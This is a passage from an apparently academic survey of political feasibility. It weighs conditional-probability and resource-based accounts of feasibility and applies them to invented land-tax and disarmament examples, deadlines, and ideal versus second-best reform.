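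The exception depends on what would happen if someone tried, and some people may be unable to bring themselves to try. One defence of the conditional analysis of ability holds that we are mistaken when we judge such people unable to act. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that this defence either exposes the analysis to obvious counterexamples or leaves the problem unsolved. Gilabert helped to develop the conditional account of feasibility, so he would have known its attractions.

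Lawford-Smith treats other people's motivation differently. It is part of the circumstances in which the agent acts, so it is a soft constraint on her success. Without this restriction, the account would far overrate the feasibility of collective projects. Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, points out that mass nose-touching of the kind Collins describes would be extremely likely to succeed if everybody tried. By the same reasoning, nuclear disarmament would be highly feasible, since the nuclear powers would probably manage it if they all sincerely tried. But none of them can make the others try. A government deciding whether to start needs to know its chances given what the other governments are actually like, including how they would respond to its first move.

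This is awkward when people share a project. If you are known to be unreliable, my plan is more likely to succeed, and so more feasible, without you. You then have no part to play and apparently no duty to play it. Lawford-Smith accepts this, though you may still deserve blame for being someone nobody can count on.

A sequence whose later steps belong to other people will therefore usually be less feasible for the person who starts it than for someone who controls those steps. In Silva's similar comparison about health care, a senator can improve a bill's chance of passing just by voting for it, while a small group of volunteers with ordinary jobs first has to persuade voters and politicians. Read literally, the scalar formula does not show this difference, because it selects the best action open to *any* agent and so gives the bill the same number whoever is asking. Lawford-Smith says that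 we should normally assess feasibility from the point of view of the agent whose project it is, and for a sequence this is essential.

Most long plans outlast the government that begins them. Treating the state as one agent that keeps trying for twenty years ignores the possibility that a later government will abandon the plan. When a government cannot bind its successors, it is better to treat each government as a separate agent. The willingness of later governments then becomes a soft constraint on the present one, and the plan looks much less likely to succeed. Hamlin says that the idea of trying needs much more work, and long plans are one case where it does.

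Wiens (2012), in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects that Lawford-Smith's account leaves out whatever prevents agents from trying. He prefers to measure feasibility by the resources people have or could obtain, including motivation. Lawford-Smith's account already includes obstacles that come from another agent's reluctance, but the objection is stronger when the obstacle is within the agent. For example, the parties in a coalition government have to agree on a bill before the government can try to reform the tax system, and agreeing may be the most difficult part. An assessment that assumes the coalition tries will leave this difficulty out.

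### A land tax in three steps

A simple case shows how the probabilities combine. Imagine that a finance ministry wants to tax land according to its value. It has to survey the land, then compile a register of who owns each plot, and then persuade parliament to pass a law. All the figures here are invented. If the ministry tries, the survey has a 0.9 chance of success. Once there is a survey, the register has a 0.8 chance. Once there is a register, parliament has a 0.5 chance of passing the law. The chance of getting the tax is

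0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

A sequence can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely step, and it is usually less likely. A planner who looks at the steps one at a time may overestimate the sequence's chances, because each step here has at least an even chance and their average is about 0.73. Stemplowska applies the same arithmetic to actions that people perform together, where she thinks the relevant probability is that everyone does their part in concert.

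Each number is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of a register is 0.8 once the survey exists, but only 0.72 today. Parliament might have only a 0.1 chance of passing the law this year, when nobody could collect the tax. If the planner multiplied by 0.1, she would ignore the purpose of the survey and the register. An early success can also make a later step harder. For example, landowners who see surveyors in their fields may start to lobby against the law. If that is likely, the 0.5 chance of passing the law should already reflect it.

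The calculation also shows where help would do the most good. If the ministry could raise the law's chance from 0.5 to 0.6, the tax's chance would rise to 0.43, compared with only 0.40 if it raised the survey's chance from 0.9 to 1. Ten extra percentage points add more at the weakest step because they are multiplied by the chances of the other two steps, which are higher.

If parliament asks the question instead, its own reluctance no longer counts, and a majority that tried to pass the law would almost certainly succeed. The tax then has about a 0.72 chance, provided the ministry would carry out the survey and the register when asked. The same tax is therefore twice as feasible for parliament as for the ministry. Both figures are correct, because parliament controls the votes and cannot use a lack of them as an excuse, whereas the ministry has to treat them as given.

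A bank that lends money to landowners would want to know how likely the tax is to arrive, which neither figure gives. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the ministry will try, and the tax will not come about otherwise, the probability is 0.25 × 0.36, or 0.09, where 0.36 is the chance of success if the ministry tries. In *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, Carey (2025) argues that judgements of feasibility serve several purposes, including assigning blame and making predictions. Leaving out the agent's own motivation suits assigning blame, but a prediction has to include it.

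Reading P(O | A) as the chance that an action would *produce* an outcome raises a subtler problem. Suppose ministries usually begin surveys only when parliament already favours the tax. News that a ministry has begun is then evidence that parliament favours the tax, which makes the tax quite probable given that news. But a ministry facing a hostile parliament would not necessarily have the same chance if it sent out surveyors. Lawford-Smith acknowledges in a note that decision theorists have found difficulties of this kind with conditional probabilities. If these difficulties also affect feasibility, she would replace the conditional probability with a counterfactual, which concerns what would happen if the agent acted. A planner choosing what to do should want the counterfactual either way.

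### Adding another route

The ministry may have more than one way to get its tax. Suppose that towns could tax land under powers they already hold, and that the ministry has a 0.3 chance of persuading enough of them to do so. If this plan and the national one succeed or fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.64 × 0.7, or 0.448, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.55.

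Suppose instead that the alternative replaces the survey and the register with owners' own declarations of what they hold and what it is worth. This has a 0.6 chance of producing a usable list, but the ministry still needs parliament to pass the same law, which has a 0.5 chance. So the declaration plan has a 0.3 chance of success, the same as the plan involving the towns. But if parliament rejects the law, the survey and the declarations are both useless.

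To find the combined chance, we have to treat the law separately. If it passes, the tax fails only if the survey and register fail (probability 0.28) and the declarations also fail (probability 0.4). Assuming these failures are independent, the probability of both is 0.112, so at least one list is ready with probability 0.888. The law has only a 0.5 chance of passing, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.888, or about 0.44. The declaration plan therefore adds 0.08 to the original 0.36, whereas the towns added 0.19. Even if the ministry adds more ways of listing land, its chance cannot rise above 0.5 while all of them depend on that law.

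Routes can share a weakness even when they have no step in common. The national tax and the town taxes might both fail if house prices fell and voters turned against taxing property. Because of this shared risk, the true figure is below 0.55. Similarly, offering five routes to disarmament does little to show that disarmament is feasible if all five need the same two rivals to trust each other.

The two routes must also be what Hamlin calls "co-feasible", meaning that the ministry can follow both. If it has only enough staff for either the survey or the negotiations with the towns, it cannot do both. Its best action is then the survey, and the scalar feasibility of the tax stays at 0.36. It might turn to the towns if the survey failed, but only if enough money and time remained.

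### Deadlines

Suppose the state needs the revenue within ten years, and the survey, the register and the law take four years each. Done one after another, they take twelve years, so the chance of having the tax in time is zero even if each step is certain to succeed. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps will not show this, because it leaves out how long the steps take.

The ministry can meet the deadline only if some of the work overlaps. It cannot complete the register without the survey, but parliament could consider the law while officials compile the register, which would bring the total down to eight years. However, the law's 0.5 chance of passing was based on members having a finished register when they vote. If they are more hesitant without one, and the law's chance falls to 0.4, the tax has a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.29. That is lower than the 0.36 chance when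 the steps are done in order, but much better than missing the deadline. In general, a planner gains less from overlapping two steps the more one depends on the other.

Delays matter even when the planned schedule fits the deadline. Suppose each of the three steps is planned to take three years, has a 0.7 chance of finishing on time, and takes five years otherwise. Together they will take nine years if none runs late and at least eleven if any does, so meeting a ten-year deadline requires all three to finish on time. The chance of that is 0.7³, or about 0.34. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.36, so if lateness is unrelated to success, the chance of having the tax within ten years is about 0.34 × 0.36, or 0.12. A planner who ignored delays because nine years is less than ten would estimate 0.36, which is three times too high.

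### The untrained surgeon

Stemplowska tests the binary formula with a case that Silva reports, in which a person with no medical background performs open-heart surgery. Nothing in logic or the laws of nature prevents her from making the right movements, and with wild luck the patient might recover. The probability of success is therefore above zero, so the formula implies that the operation is feasible for her. Stemplowska thinks this is wrong. On her own account, roughly, an action is feasible when the people who would perform it know how to do it and respond appropriately to incentives.

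The case is a problem for definitions of feasibility that accept any chance of success above zero, but not for Brennan and Southwood's, which requires a reasonable chance.

Silva agrees that the surgeon's knowledge matters but denies that the case refutes Gilabert and Lawford-Smith. He says that their account concerns intentional action, and he explains what this requires using a distinction from the philosopher Randolph Clarke. Anyone holding a fair die has the "simple" ability to throw a six, which requires no skill or intention. A "wide" ability requires the relevant know-how, the physical and psychological capacity to use it, and an opportunity to do so. The untrained surgeon has at most a simple ability to save her patient. Silva compares her to somebody who knows no Portuguese but happens to utter a series of Portuguese sentences, and whom we would not describe as able to speak the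 language.

This restriction is sensible, but it adds something to the formula. Silva says that we could often restate Lawford-Smith's definition in terms of wide ability without changing its meaning. This fails for the surgeon, because she has a positive probability of success but no wide ability. Silva allows in a note that one might give her operation a very low scalar feasibility, since even a 0.001% chance is more than zero. This does no harm when ranking options, because nobody would choose her over a trained surgeon or even a fast ambulance. It does matter when someone uses the binary test to show that she was able to save the patient and therefore had a duty to.

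Lucky successes also raise the question of whether an outcome must have been feasible because it happened. If the untrained surgeon did save her patient, Lawford-Smith would have to say that saving him had been feasible, because she thinks that whatever is actual is feasible, at least in the binary sense. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, notes that philosophers dispute this inference, and he and Wiens have argued against it. The dispute affects the claim that we know the emancipation of slaves was feasible because it happened. But someone who rejects the inference in general can still accept this claim, since emancipation owed a great deal to people who worked for it deliberately over many years.

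Requiring intentional action still allows some gambles. The ministry can intend to get its bill passed even if it has only an even chance, because it knows how to draft legislation and argue for it, and the uncertainty comes from how members will vote. The surgeon, by contrast, does not know how to do her own part. The ministry does not need all the relevant skills at the outset, since it could hire people to teach its clerks. But a plan that relies on untrained clerks happening to draw a million boundaries correctly fails Silva's test, even though its probability of success is above zero. The ministry has to include the training as a further step, which takes time and might fail.

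## Which resources can be built up along the way

Training clerks costs money, and the finance ministry may need the same money for surveyors. A plan can fail even if the ministry knows how to take every step, because the early steps can use up resources that the later ones need. But the ministry might be able to raise more money before it starts, so its present budget alone doesn't show whether the plan is feasible. On Wiens's account, feasibility depends on what resources people have, what they could turn them into, and whether that would be enough.

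Wiens starts from the production possibility frontier, a concept from economics. A farm with a fixed amount of land, labour and machinery can grow wheat, potatoes or a mix of both. The frontier marks the largest combinations it can produce, and anything beyond it is infeasible. Wiens applies the idea to social and political arrangements, adding technology, institutions and motivation to the inputs. Motivational resources are what people could bring themselves to do, given their fears, prejudices, incentives and social norms. A shortage of motivation rules out only what people are incapable of choosing, so a minister who would simply rather not tax land does not lack the motivational resources to do it.

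Wiens's account has to include both how much of each of these inputs an outcome requires and how much people can acquire. A stable bridge, for example, needs a certain amount of steel and concrete no matter who builds it, and a particular builder can get only so much of each.

### The model

To make this precise, Wiens uses possible worlds, a philosopher's device in which each "world" is one complete way that things might go. He describes a world *w* at a time *t* by four things:

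w_t = ⟨r, v, c, s⟩

Here *r* is the stock of resources, *v* is the set of ways to convert one resource into another, *c* is the set of causal processes by which people use resources to change society, and *s* is the resulting state of affairs. In the land-tax example, *r* includes the ministry's money, its staff and its support in parliament. Training belongs to *v* because it turns money into skilled clerks. The procedure for turning a bill into law by majority vote belongs to *c*. At the start, *s* is a country with no land tax. A world's history is a series of these descriptions, one for each moment.

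A stock of resources is attainable if people could reach it from their present stock through the conversions and investments open to them. An outcome passes the test if the actual world's causal processes could produce it from some attainable stock. Equivalently, we can consider all the worlds that match ours in all four respects at the moment of judgement and differ only in what happens next. An outcome is feasible by a given date only if it occurs by that date in at least one of these worlds, and it is feasible for a particular agent only if her actions help to bring it about in such a world.

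Wiens once thought that passing this test was enough to make an outcome feasible, but he now offers it only as a necessary condition. One reason for caution is that the untrained surgeon's operation passes the test, because she succeeds by luck in some world that starts exactly like ours, yet hardly anyone would call it feasible. Our diplomat could therefore use the model to rule out disarmament if he could show that no attainable stock would produce it, but a campaigner could not use it to prove that disarmament is feasible.

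Probability has no role in the test either. Wiens thinks probability matters when people choose a policy, because they care about what to expect, but not when they judge whether an outcome is feasible. The land tax would pass the test whether its chance of success were 0.36 or one in a million.

### Meeting every requirement at once

Wiens imagines an outcome that requires 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 units of motivation, 5 units of technology and $15 million. The numbers are only there to make the point easier to follow, since nobody can really measure motivation in units. People might be able to meet each requirement separately but not all four together, because what they use for one is no longer available for another.

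Suppose, using figures of our own, that an outcome requires 12 units of institutional capacity and $15 million. A government has 10 units and $18 million, and each extra unit costs $2 million in training and new offices. The two extra units would cost $4 million and leave $14 million, so the outcome is infeasible by this route. Someone who checked each requirement separately would miss this, because the government can afford the two units and already has more than $15 million.

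The same thing can happen between the steps of a plan. Leaving chance aside for now, suppose the finance ministry has $9 million and the support of 60 members in a parliament of 100. It needs a survey, then a register costing $5 million, then 51 votes for the law. A private firm would charge $6 million for the survey. The ministry's own officials could do it for $3 million, but only by entering farms without permission, which would offend landowners and lose the ministry 12 votes.

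If the ministry hires the firm, it has $3 million left and cannot pay for the register. If it uses its own officials, it can pay for the register, but it then has 48 votes and loses in parliament. Neither route leads to a tax, even though the ministry can afford each step taken separately.

Resource stocks can grow, so Wiens tests attainable stocks as well as the present one. He notes that people can invest some of their political will in reforming an institution so that it handles later problems better. The ministry might spend $1 million on a trial survey in one town, and good results might persuade the treasury to add $3 million the following year. The ministry would then have $11 million, exactly enough for the private firm and the register, and still have its 60 votes. The trial taxes nobody and covers almost none of the country, but the whole plan depends on this enabling step. It also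 takes a year, so a ministry with a tight deadline may be unable to use it.

Votes, trust and goodwill are easier to overlook than money, because nobody keeps accounts of them. A government that pushes an unpopular inspection agreement through its legislature may use up the support it needs to ratify cuts in warheads later.

### The case against the conditional account

Wiens presents his model as an alternative to the conditional account. He doesn't claim to refute that account, but he finds several faults in it, including its treatment of money and institutions as soft constraints when both have hard limits.

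Silva accepts that some economic and institutional constraints are hard, and on his view those limits were never soft. He says that a theory that needed an infinite amount of money would be metaphysically impossible to carry out, and that it is conceptually impossible for a liberal democracy and a ruthless theocracy to govern the same people in the same territory. These cases are easy because nobody proposes either. A harder case is a ministry that needs $15 million and could raise at most $14 million, since $15 million is not a metaphysically impossible sum. Silva could say that the most this ministry can raise is a hard constraint for this ministry, just as the builder cannot spend more this year than he could get by any means. That seems right, but "what it could get by any means" is very close to Wiens's attainable stock, so on money, at least, the two accounts differ less than either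 side suggests.

Wiens also appeals to how people use the word "feasible". In 2012 Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, said that 2017 was not a feasible date for starting a continental free-trade regime, because it would not run smoothly under conditions in Africa. In the same year Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, said it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because its growth would suffer with existing technology. Both men were using the word in its yes-or-no sense, and neither meant that the proposal was logically or physically impossible.

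Jonathan's remark supports Wiens because it is about whether the regime would work. Ghosh's remark is weaker evidence. He seems to be saying that deeper cuts would cost too much, and Southwood lists high cost among the bad reasons for calling something infeasible. People sometimes use the word "infeasible" mistakenly, so an account of feasibility need not fit every ordinary use of it.

Finally, Wiens objects that the conditional account ignores the agent's own reluctance, which is not always shameful. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, decent but cautious people may be unable to bring themselves to go first. He thinks this happened between the two world wars, when international economic cooperation broke down.

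The conditional account can explain part of this, since it counts the other governments' unwillingness as a soft constraint. The two accounts disagree when every government would reciprocate but none believes that the others would. Each would succeed if it tried, so on the conditional account cooperation is highly feasible for all of them. On Wiens's account it may be infeasible until something assures them that the others would reciprocate. Two nuclear rivals in this position would benefit from knowing that a bold opening move would work, but also from understanding why neither will make it and why a modest inspection scheme might have to come first.

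Lawford-Smith assumes that the agent tries because she thinks people should not escape their duties by being unwilling. Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, replies that this begs the question, since the dispute is over whether a lack of motivation can ever cancel a duty. Silva objects instead that her conclusion does not follow, because the fact that someone deserves blame for not acting does not show what makes an outcome more or less likely. He reaches the same conclusion without her moral premise by adopting the conditional analysis of ability, which already assumes that the agent tries. He concedes that someone attacked by an armed robber may be too frightened even to try, but he thinks such cases have little to do with politics, where voters, shoppers and taxpayers can nearly always try.

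### Whose resources, and for which goals

Silva draws a further objection from his comparison between the senator and the volunteers. He thinks Wiens should count the resources of a particular agent instead of counting those of the world at large, because what limits the volunteers may not limit the senator.

Wiens can reply that his model partly allows for agents, since it counts an outcome as feasible for someone if her actions are involved in the process that produces it. But the stock of resources in the formula, *r*, still includes everybody's. Read literally, this makes health-care reform as feasible for a volunteer who hands out one leaflet as for the senator, provided the leaflet plays some part in the bill's passing. Silva is right to reject this. The finance ministry cannot spend the army's budget, so a planner who counted that budget in the ministry's *r* would reach the wrong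 answer. A fairly simple repair is to let *r* stand for what the agent controls, and to treat persuading other people to contribute as one of her ways of obtaining more.

Silva also objects that Wiens's approach tests whether goals can be satisfied jointly. To find out whether he can bake a chocolate cake next Sunday, Silva says, he would have to check whether he could make it along with all his other favourite desserts, starters, main courses and drinks, which he considers absurd. He would rather judge one goal at a time, then ask which goals he could pursue together when deciding what to do all things considered. At that stage, a group of volunteers might find that it could campaign to abolish the Electoral College or to reform health care, but not both.

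This is sensible advice about separate goals, and Wiens invites the objection by mentioning that freedom and equality may compete for the same resources. But his example with the 12 units and the $15 million is about a single goal. The eggs, the oven and the two free hours are all requirements of the same cake, and Silva cannot bake it if fetching the eggs would take up the two hours. The steps of a staged plan are likewise all requirements of one goal, so a planner has to check them together from the beginning.

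Silva also notes that some goals are feasible only when pursued together with others. A land register might be too expensive if it served only a tax, but affordable if the courts, which need it to settle boundary disputes, shared the cost. Someone who judged goals one at a time would not see this until the second stage, and the register may already have been rejected by then.

### Feasible later, or feasible now by a long route

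Several philosophers think people can have a duty to make a goal feasible if it is not feasible yet. Gilabert, in *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), calls these "dynamic duties", duties to expand agents' power to fulfil ambitious principles of justice. Wiens objects in a footnote that the idea makes no sense on his own account, because any goal we could reach after such preparation is already feasible, "albeit by a complicated and protracted series of steps".

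Silva's counter-example is same-sex marriage in the United States. He says legalisation was not highly feasible in the 1980s, even by a long route. The make-up of the electorate was part of what changed. Support still varied widely by generation in 2017, when 73% of Millennials were in favour, compared with 41% of people born between 1928 and 1945.

However, Silva replies in terms of degrees to a charge that Wiens made about feasibility in the yes-or-no sense. Silva admits this in a note, explaining that he discusses degrees because most pressing social issues involve them. Something could have been feasible in 1988 without being highly feasible, so the example does not refute the charge as Wiens made it. Much of the change came from the passage of time and not from anyone's campaign, but this does not help Silva's reply either, because the worlds in Wiens's model unfold over time and a route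 can include waiting for a new generation of voters.

Stating a deadline removes some of the dispute, but every claim also needs a second date, for when we make the judgement. Suppose again that the survey, the register and the law take four years each and have to come in that order. "Infeasible now, feasible later" could then mean any of these things:

| What the speaker means | Example | Can both halves be true in Wiens's model? |
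|---|---|---|
| One judgement, two deadlines | In year 0, a tax by year 10 is infeasible and a tax by year 12 is feasible | Yes |
| Two judgements, the same interval | A tax within five years is infeasible in year 0 and feasible in year 8 | Yes |
| Two judgements, the same deadline | A tax by year 12 is infeasible in year 0 and feasible in year 8 | No |

The last claim fails because the actual situation in year 8 was one of the futures possible in year 0. Anything the ministry can reach from there by year 12 was therefore already reachable by year 12 when it began. With a fixed deadline, the set of feasible outcomes can only shrink or stay the same as time passes. If the survey takes five years, for instance, a tax by year 12 is no longer feasible.

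People who say that a reform has become feasible usually mean that it can now be achieved in the near future, whereas before it could not. This is the second claim in the table, and Wiens's model does not make it incoherent. His charge of incoherence succeeds only against someone who holds the deadline fixed or leaves it out.

Degrees of feasibility, by contrast, can rise over time even when the deadline stays the same. In the land-tax example, the ministry starts with a 0.36 chance of getting its tax. The chance rises to 0.40 once the survey has succeeded and to 0.50 once the register exists. Similarly, legalisation by 2015 was more feasible as judged in 2010 than in 1988, because a good deal of public opinion had turned by 2010, and in 1988 nobody could be sure that it would. Silva is therefore right about degrees of feasibility, though Wiens is right about the yes-or-no sense with a fixed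 deadline.

Gilabert's duties still apply in a different form. If disarmament by 2050 is already feasible by a long route, governments cannot have a duty to *make* it feasible by then, but they can have a duty to start along the route and keep it open. The choice between these descriptions seems to matter little. Wiens's paper on motivation raises a more serious difficulty. It discusses abilities that people could acquire "by a protracted series of steps into the indefinite future", and cites Jensen as well as Gilabert. Wiens imagines someone who ought to give more to charity and doesn't want to. Some series of steps would make her more generous, but she may lack the motivation to take those steps too. In that case, he says, the defenders of dynamic duties have not shown that she has even the long-range ability.

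Whether she really lacks the ability depends on the earlier question of whether reluctance can remove an ability. A planner should take the warning seriously either way. Inspections may build trust between rivals, but rivals who distrust each other may refuse them. A sequence meant to create motivation has to start with a step that people are already motivated to take, such as a visit to a single disused base.

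### Holding fixed what?

Dates do not remove every ambiguity. In *The Concept of Feasibility*, Guillery challenges Wiens on how many times people may transform their resources before the result stops counting as attainable. If they may do so only once, the test is too strict. A policy might need more money, and raising it might depend on first changing public opinion about government spending. That takes two transformations, but the policy could be well within reach if opinion is easy to change. If people may transform their resources any number of times, the test excludes very little. Some series of changes would almost certainly give the United Kingdom a proportional voting system, yet someone who calls it infeasible there is not obviously wrong.

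A deadline helps, because only so many transformations fit into ten years. Wiens can also point out that his test is only a necessary condition, so a voting system that passes it may still be infeasible for some other reason. But neither answer explains what someone who calls the reform infeasible has got right. Guillery's *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy* suggests that this person may be thinking of the big parties, which have no interest in changing a system that gives them most of the seats. Someone else may agree about the parties and the deadline but call the reform feasible because nothing in human nature prevents it. They disagree because only the first person treats the parties' interests as fixed.

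Guillery concludes that "feasible" has several legitimate senses, which differ in the facts they hold fixed, and that none is correct for every purpose. If someone asks whether a reform is feasible, we can reasonably reply "holding fixed what?". If we hold every fact fixed, only the status quo is feasible, and if we hold none fixed, everything is, except perhaps the logically impossible. Most real claims fall between these extremes. Guillery regards Lawford-Smith's line between hard and soft constraints as one arbitrary way to divide this range. He also restates Jensen's categories in these terms, so that what a person can do only after an enabling step is what becomes feasible when we let more of the present facts change.

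Once someone has chosen which facts to hold fixed, *The Concept of Feasibility* gives a yes-or-no definition. An outcome is feasible for an agent if, given those facts, it is possible for her to bring it about "safely and competently" through intentional action. She acts competently if her success is due in sufficient part to her skill, which excludes the untrained surgeon. She acts safely if she would not easily have failed. In Guillery's example, a brick wall stands between Ella, a good darts player, and the board. A landslide might happen to leave a boulder where she could stand on it and throw over the wall. She would then deserve credit for hitting the bullseye, but doing so is not feasible for her now, because it depends on a freak accident. A disarmament plan that relied on a sudden change of heart in a rival government would have the same defect, however skilful the diplomats were.

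Which facts to hold fixed depends on the decision. Guillery describes a minor party that wants participatory democracy, in which citizens take part directly in government. If the party is deciding whether to form a coalition in the present parliament, public opinion, the voting system and the strength of the other parties all seem relevant. If together they rule out success, the party plausibly has no duty to spend its efforts that way. If it is instead considering a long campaign to change public opinion, the present state of opinion is no longer an obvious reason to give up, though some deep fact about human nature might be.

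He doesn't offer a general rule for choosing the facts, and without one the account can look too accommodating, since almost any proposal is feasible in one sense and infeasible in another. His example suggests at least part of a rule, which is that a planner should not hold fixed what a step is meant to change, provided she has evidence that the step would change it. A government deciding whether to sign a disarmament treaty this year has to take its rivals' distrust as given, but it doesn't have to when deciding whether to open a base to foreign inspectors, because opening the base is meant to reduce that distrust. So the diplomat may be right that the treaty is infeasible, but he has not yet given a reason to keep the base closed.

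## Whether to take the first step when later steps are uncertain

The campaigner has not yet given a reason to open the base. If she can show that a visit by foreign inspectors might lead to regular inspections, then to cuts, and then to abolition, she has shown that abolition is reachable, but not that the visit is worthwhile. Similarly, a student might be able to become a concert pianist, but she would be foolish to buy a grand piano if she was almost sure to give up within a month.

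If opening the base has few drawbacks and is useful in itself, the government can do it without having an opinion about abolition. The harder decisions concern steps with immediate drawbacks that are outweighed only if other steps follow, and steps that mean giving up a better result this year. Defenders of long-term ideals think nobody can make these decisions well without a goal in mind. Their critics think the goal adds nothing or misleads people.

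### Giving up a good result for the chance of a better one

In *Justice and Feasibility*, Gilabert imagines a party leader, Celeste, who has to decide whether to join an electoral alliance with a less progressive party. If she joins, the alliance will win and enact some worthwhile policies, but the other party will set the agenda and deeper reform will become very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If she stays out, her party can keep growing and probably lead its own alliance at the next election. Joining gives the better result this year, but Gilabert thinks a responsible leader also has to consider what each choice would make possible afterwards.

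Some invented values show what her decision depends on. Say that deep reform is worth 100, joining the alliance is worth 60, and staying out without ever achieving deep reform is worth 40. By staying out, Celeste might end up 40 better off than if she had joined, or 20 worse off. If G is the gain when the sequence is complete and L is the loss when it stops after the first step, the first step is worth taking only if the chance of completing the sequence, p, satisfies

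p > L / (L + G)

For Celeste the threshold is 20/60, so she should stay out if the chance of deep reform is better than one in three. If deep reform were worth only 70, the chance would have to be better than two in three to justify staying out. The value of the end state therefore affects what she should do this year, even though it is a long way off.

The rule assumes that the sequence either finishes or stops harmlessly partway, but Gilabert points out that a first step can also make a catastrophe possible. Suppose that staying out carries a one-in-ten chance of letting an authoritarian party into power, which we value at −100. Staying out is then worth 100p + 40(0.9 − p) − 10, which exceeds 60 only if p is above about 0.57. Gilabert adds that taking one step backward to take two forward is sometimes unacceptable whatever the expected value, because the backward step violates somebody's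 rights. When nobody can assign probabilities and the stakes are extremely high, he suggests that it may be right to choose the path whose worst outcome is least bad.

Gilabert uses this kind of reasoning to support dynamic duties to expand what people can do. He gives the example of workers who campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay, shorter hours and safer workplaces. Marx expected socialist societies to pay people according to their contribution at first, and according to their needs only once there was more wealth and people had lost some of their old attitudes. A dynamic duty can also be a duty to become less powerful, and Gilabert mentions eliminating nuclear arsenals as a possible case.

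There is a duty to take the first step only if it makes the later ones more likely, and by enough to justify the sacrifices it requires. The vote plausibly did this for the workers, since politicians who needed their support had a reason to listen to them. It is less clear that Marx's first stage would have led to his second, because people used to being paid for what they contributed might have resisted a change to payment by need.

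### Whether reformers need to know the highest peak

The American philosopher A. John Simmons defends Rawls's view that theorists should describe the ideal before they discuss the transition. Wiens reports two reasons for this. Reformers cannot tell whether a policy is succeeding until they know what it is supposed to lead to. If they take whatever improvement is available, they may also get stuck at a local optimum, a state that no small change would improve although a much better one exists.

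The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks reformers can do without the ideal. He says we can tell which of two available policies is more just without it, as we can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. *Justice in Theory and Practice* (Laurence, 2023) describes a reply from Ingrid Robeyns and Simmons. They say pursuing justice is more like travelling to the tallest mountain than like comparing heights, and a traveller who knows only the heights of the nearby peaks does not know which way to walk.

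Which comparison is better depends on whether choosing now limits later choices. If Celeste could join the alliance now and lead her own just as easily at the next election, she could choose the better result each time and lose nothing, so Sen's advice would be enough. But joining would rule out deeper reform, so she has to compare what the two choices are likely to lead to, including distant outcomes, as Simmons says.

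But she only needs to know that deep reform would be a good deal better than the alliance's programme, and roughly how likely it is. She doesn't have to identify the best possible society. Whether a still better society exists matters only if her choice this year affects the chance of reaching it. Similarly, climbers stuck on a low hill need to know of a higher peak, but they don't need to know which peak is highest. Simmons's argument gives reformers a reason to have long-term goals, but those goals can be much more modest than perfect justice.

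### When getting closer makes things worse

Sen argues that even when reformers know the ideal, making a society more like it may not improve the society, because the option most like the best one is not always the next best. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is more like red wine than white wine is.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in 1956, the theorem of the second best. A market works as efficiently as possible when certain conditions all hold. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting all the others is no longer generally best, and meeting more of them can be worse than meeting fewer.

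Suppose a single firm makes all of a country's paint and pollutes a river. It keeps prices high by producing only 50 tonnes a year, while competing firms would produce 100. Taking the damage to the river into account, the best amount is 60. The government could reach it by breaking up the monopoly and also taxing the pollution, so that the competing firms would produce less. If it cannot introduce the tax, breaking up the monopoly makes things worse, even though competition is part of the best arrangement, because output rises from 50 to 100, which is much further from 60.

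The tax would also do harm by itself, because a monopolist that had to pay it would cut its output from 50 tonnes to perhaps 30. Whichever reform the government introduces first, conditions will therefore get worse until it introduces the second. The temporary harm may be worth accepting if the second reform is certain to follow within a year, but if it never comes, the country will be left worse off than when it started.

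Meeting one more condition often helps, but reformers can't assume it will, so they have to look at each case. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is sometimes used to suggest that partial reform is pointless, but it doesn't show that. For example, governments in a world that had safely given up nuclear weapons might not need emergency telephone lines between their capitals. Cutting those lines today would make our world look more like the disarmed one, but it would also make it more dangerous. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, makes a similar point about institutions that compensate victims of injustice. A perfectly just society might have none, but that is no reason for an unjust society to abolish them.

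Gilabert replies that we should measure closeness by whatever makes the ideal good. If we care about the risk of nuclear war, we should count a policy as progress when it reduces that risk, as keeping the telephone lines does. This avoids the mistake but makes the ideal less useful. Barrett argues that once we have such a measure, we can use it to compare policies directly, without asking how far each one is from perfection.

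The American philosopher Gerald Gaus tried to say exactly when the ideal would still help reformers. As Laurence explains, Gaus gives each possible society one score for how just it is and another for how closely its institutions resemble the ideal. If both scores always rise together, reformers can reach the ideal by repeatedly choosing the more just option, without needing to know what the ideal is. The ideal gives them extra guidance only when an improvement in justice would make their institutions less like the ideal ones. Even then, Gaus thinks it helps only if the ideal society is similar enough to their own for them to judge it reliably. Otherwise they would be giving up an improvement they can be fairly sure of for one they can barely assess.

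Celeste's case fits this description. The alliance would make her country more just while moving it away from deep reform, so she has something to gain by looking further ahead. Gaus's argument against waiting depends on how quickly her judgement becomes unreliable over longer periods. She may predict the next election reasonably well and have no idea what her country will need in fifty years.

Crooked Timber's *On Being Radical for Non-Ideal Reasons* (2018) describes how second-best reasoning can favour radical reforms, though it may seem to favour moderate ones. If people can get the part of an ideal they care about most only by giving up another part that they already partly have, their new goal may be further from the status quo than the ideal was. For example, the ideal might be a world with no warheads in which every state still decides who can enter its military sites. If states cannot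 have both, and abolition matters more, they may have to let foreign inspectors into any base at any time, which is a more radical change than the ideal required.

### Wiens's argument against the Target View

Wiens uses the theory of second best to argue against the Target View, which treats ideals as long-term goals. He distinguishes a version in which reformers aim at the conditions of the ideal society from one in which they aim to adopt the principles its members live by. He assumes that we ought to bring about the best *feasible* world, so each version is right only if aiming at the ideal would lead to that world.

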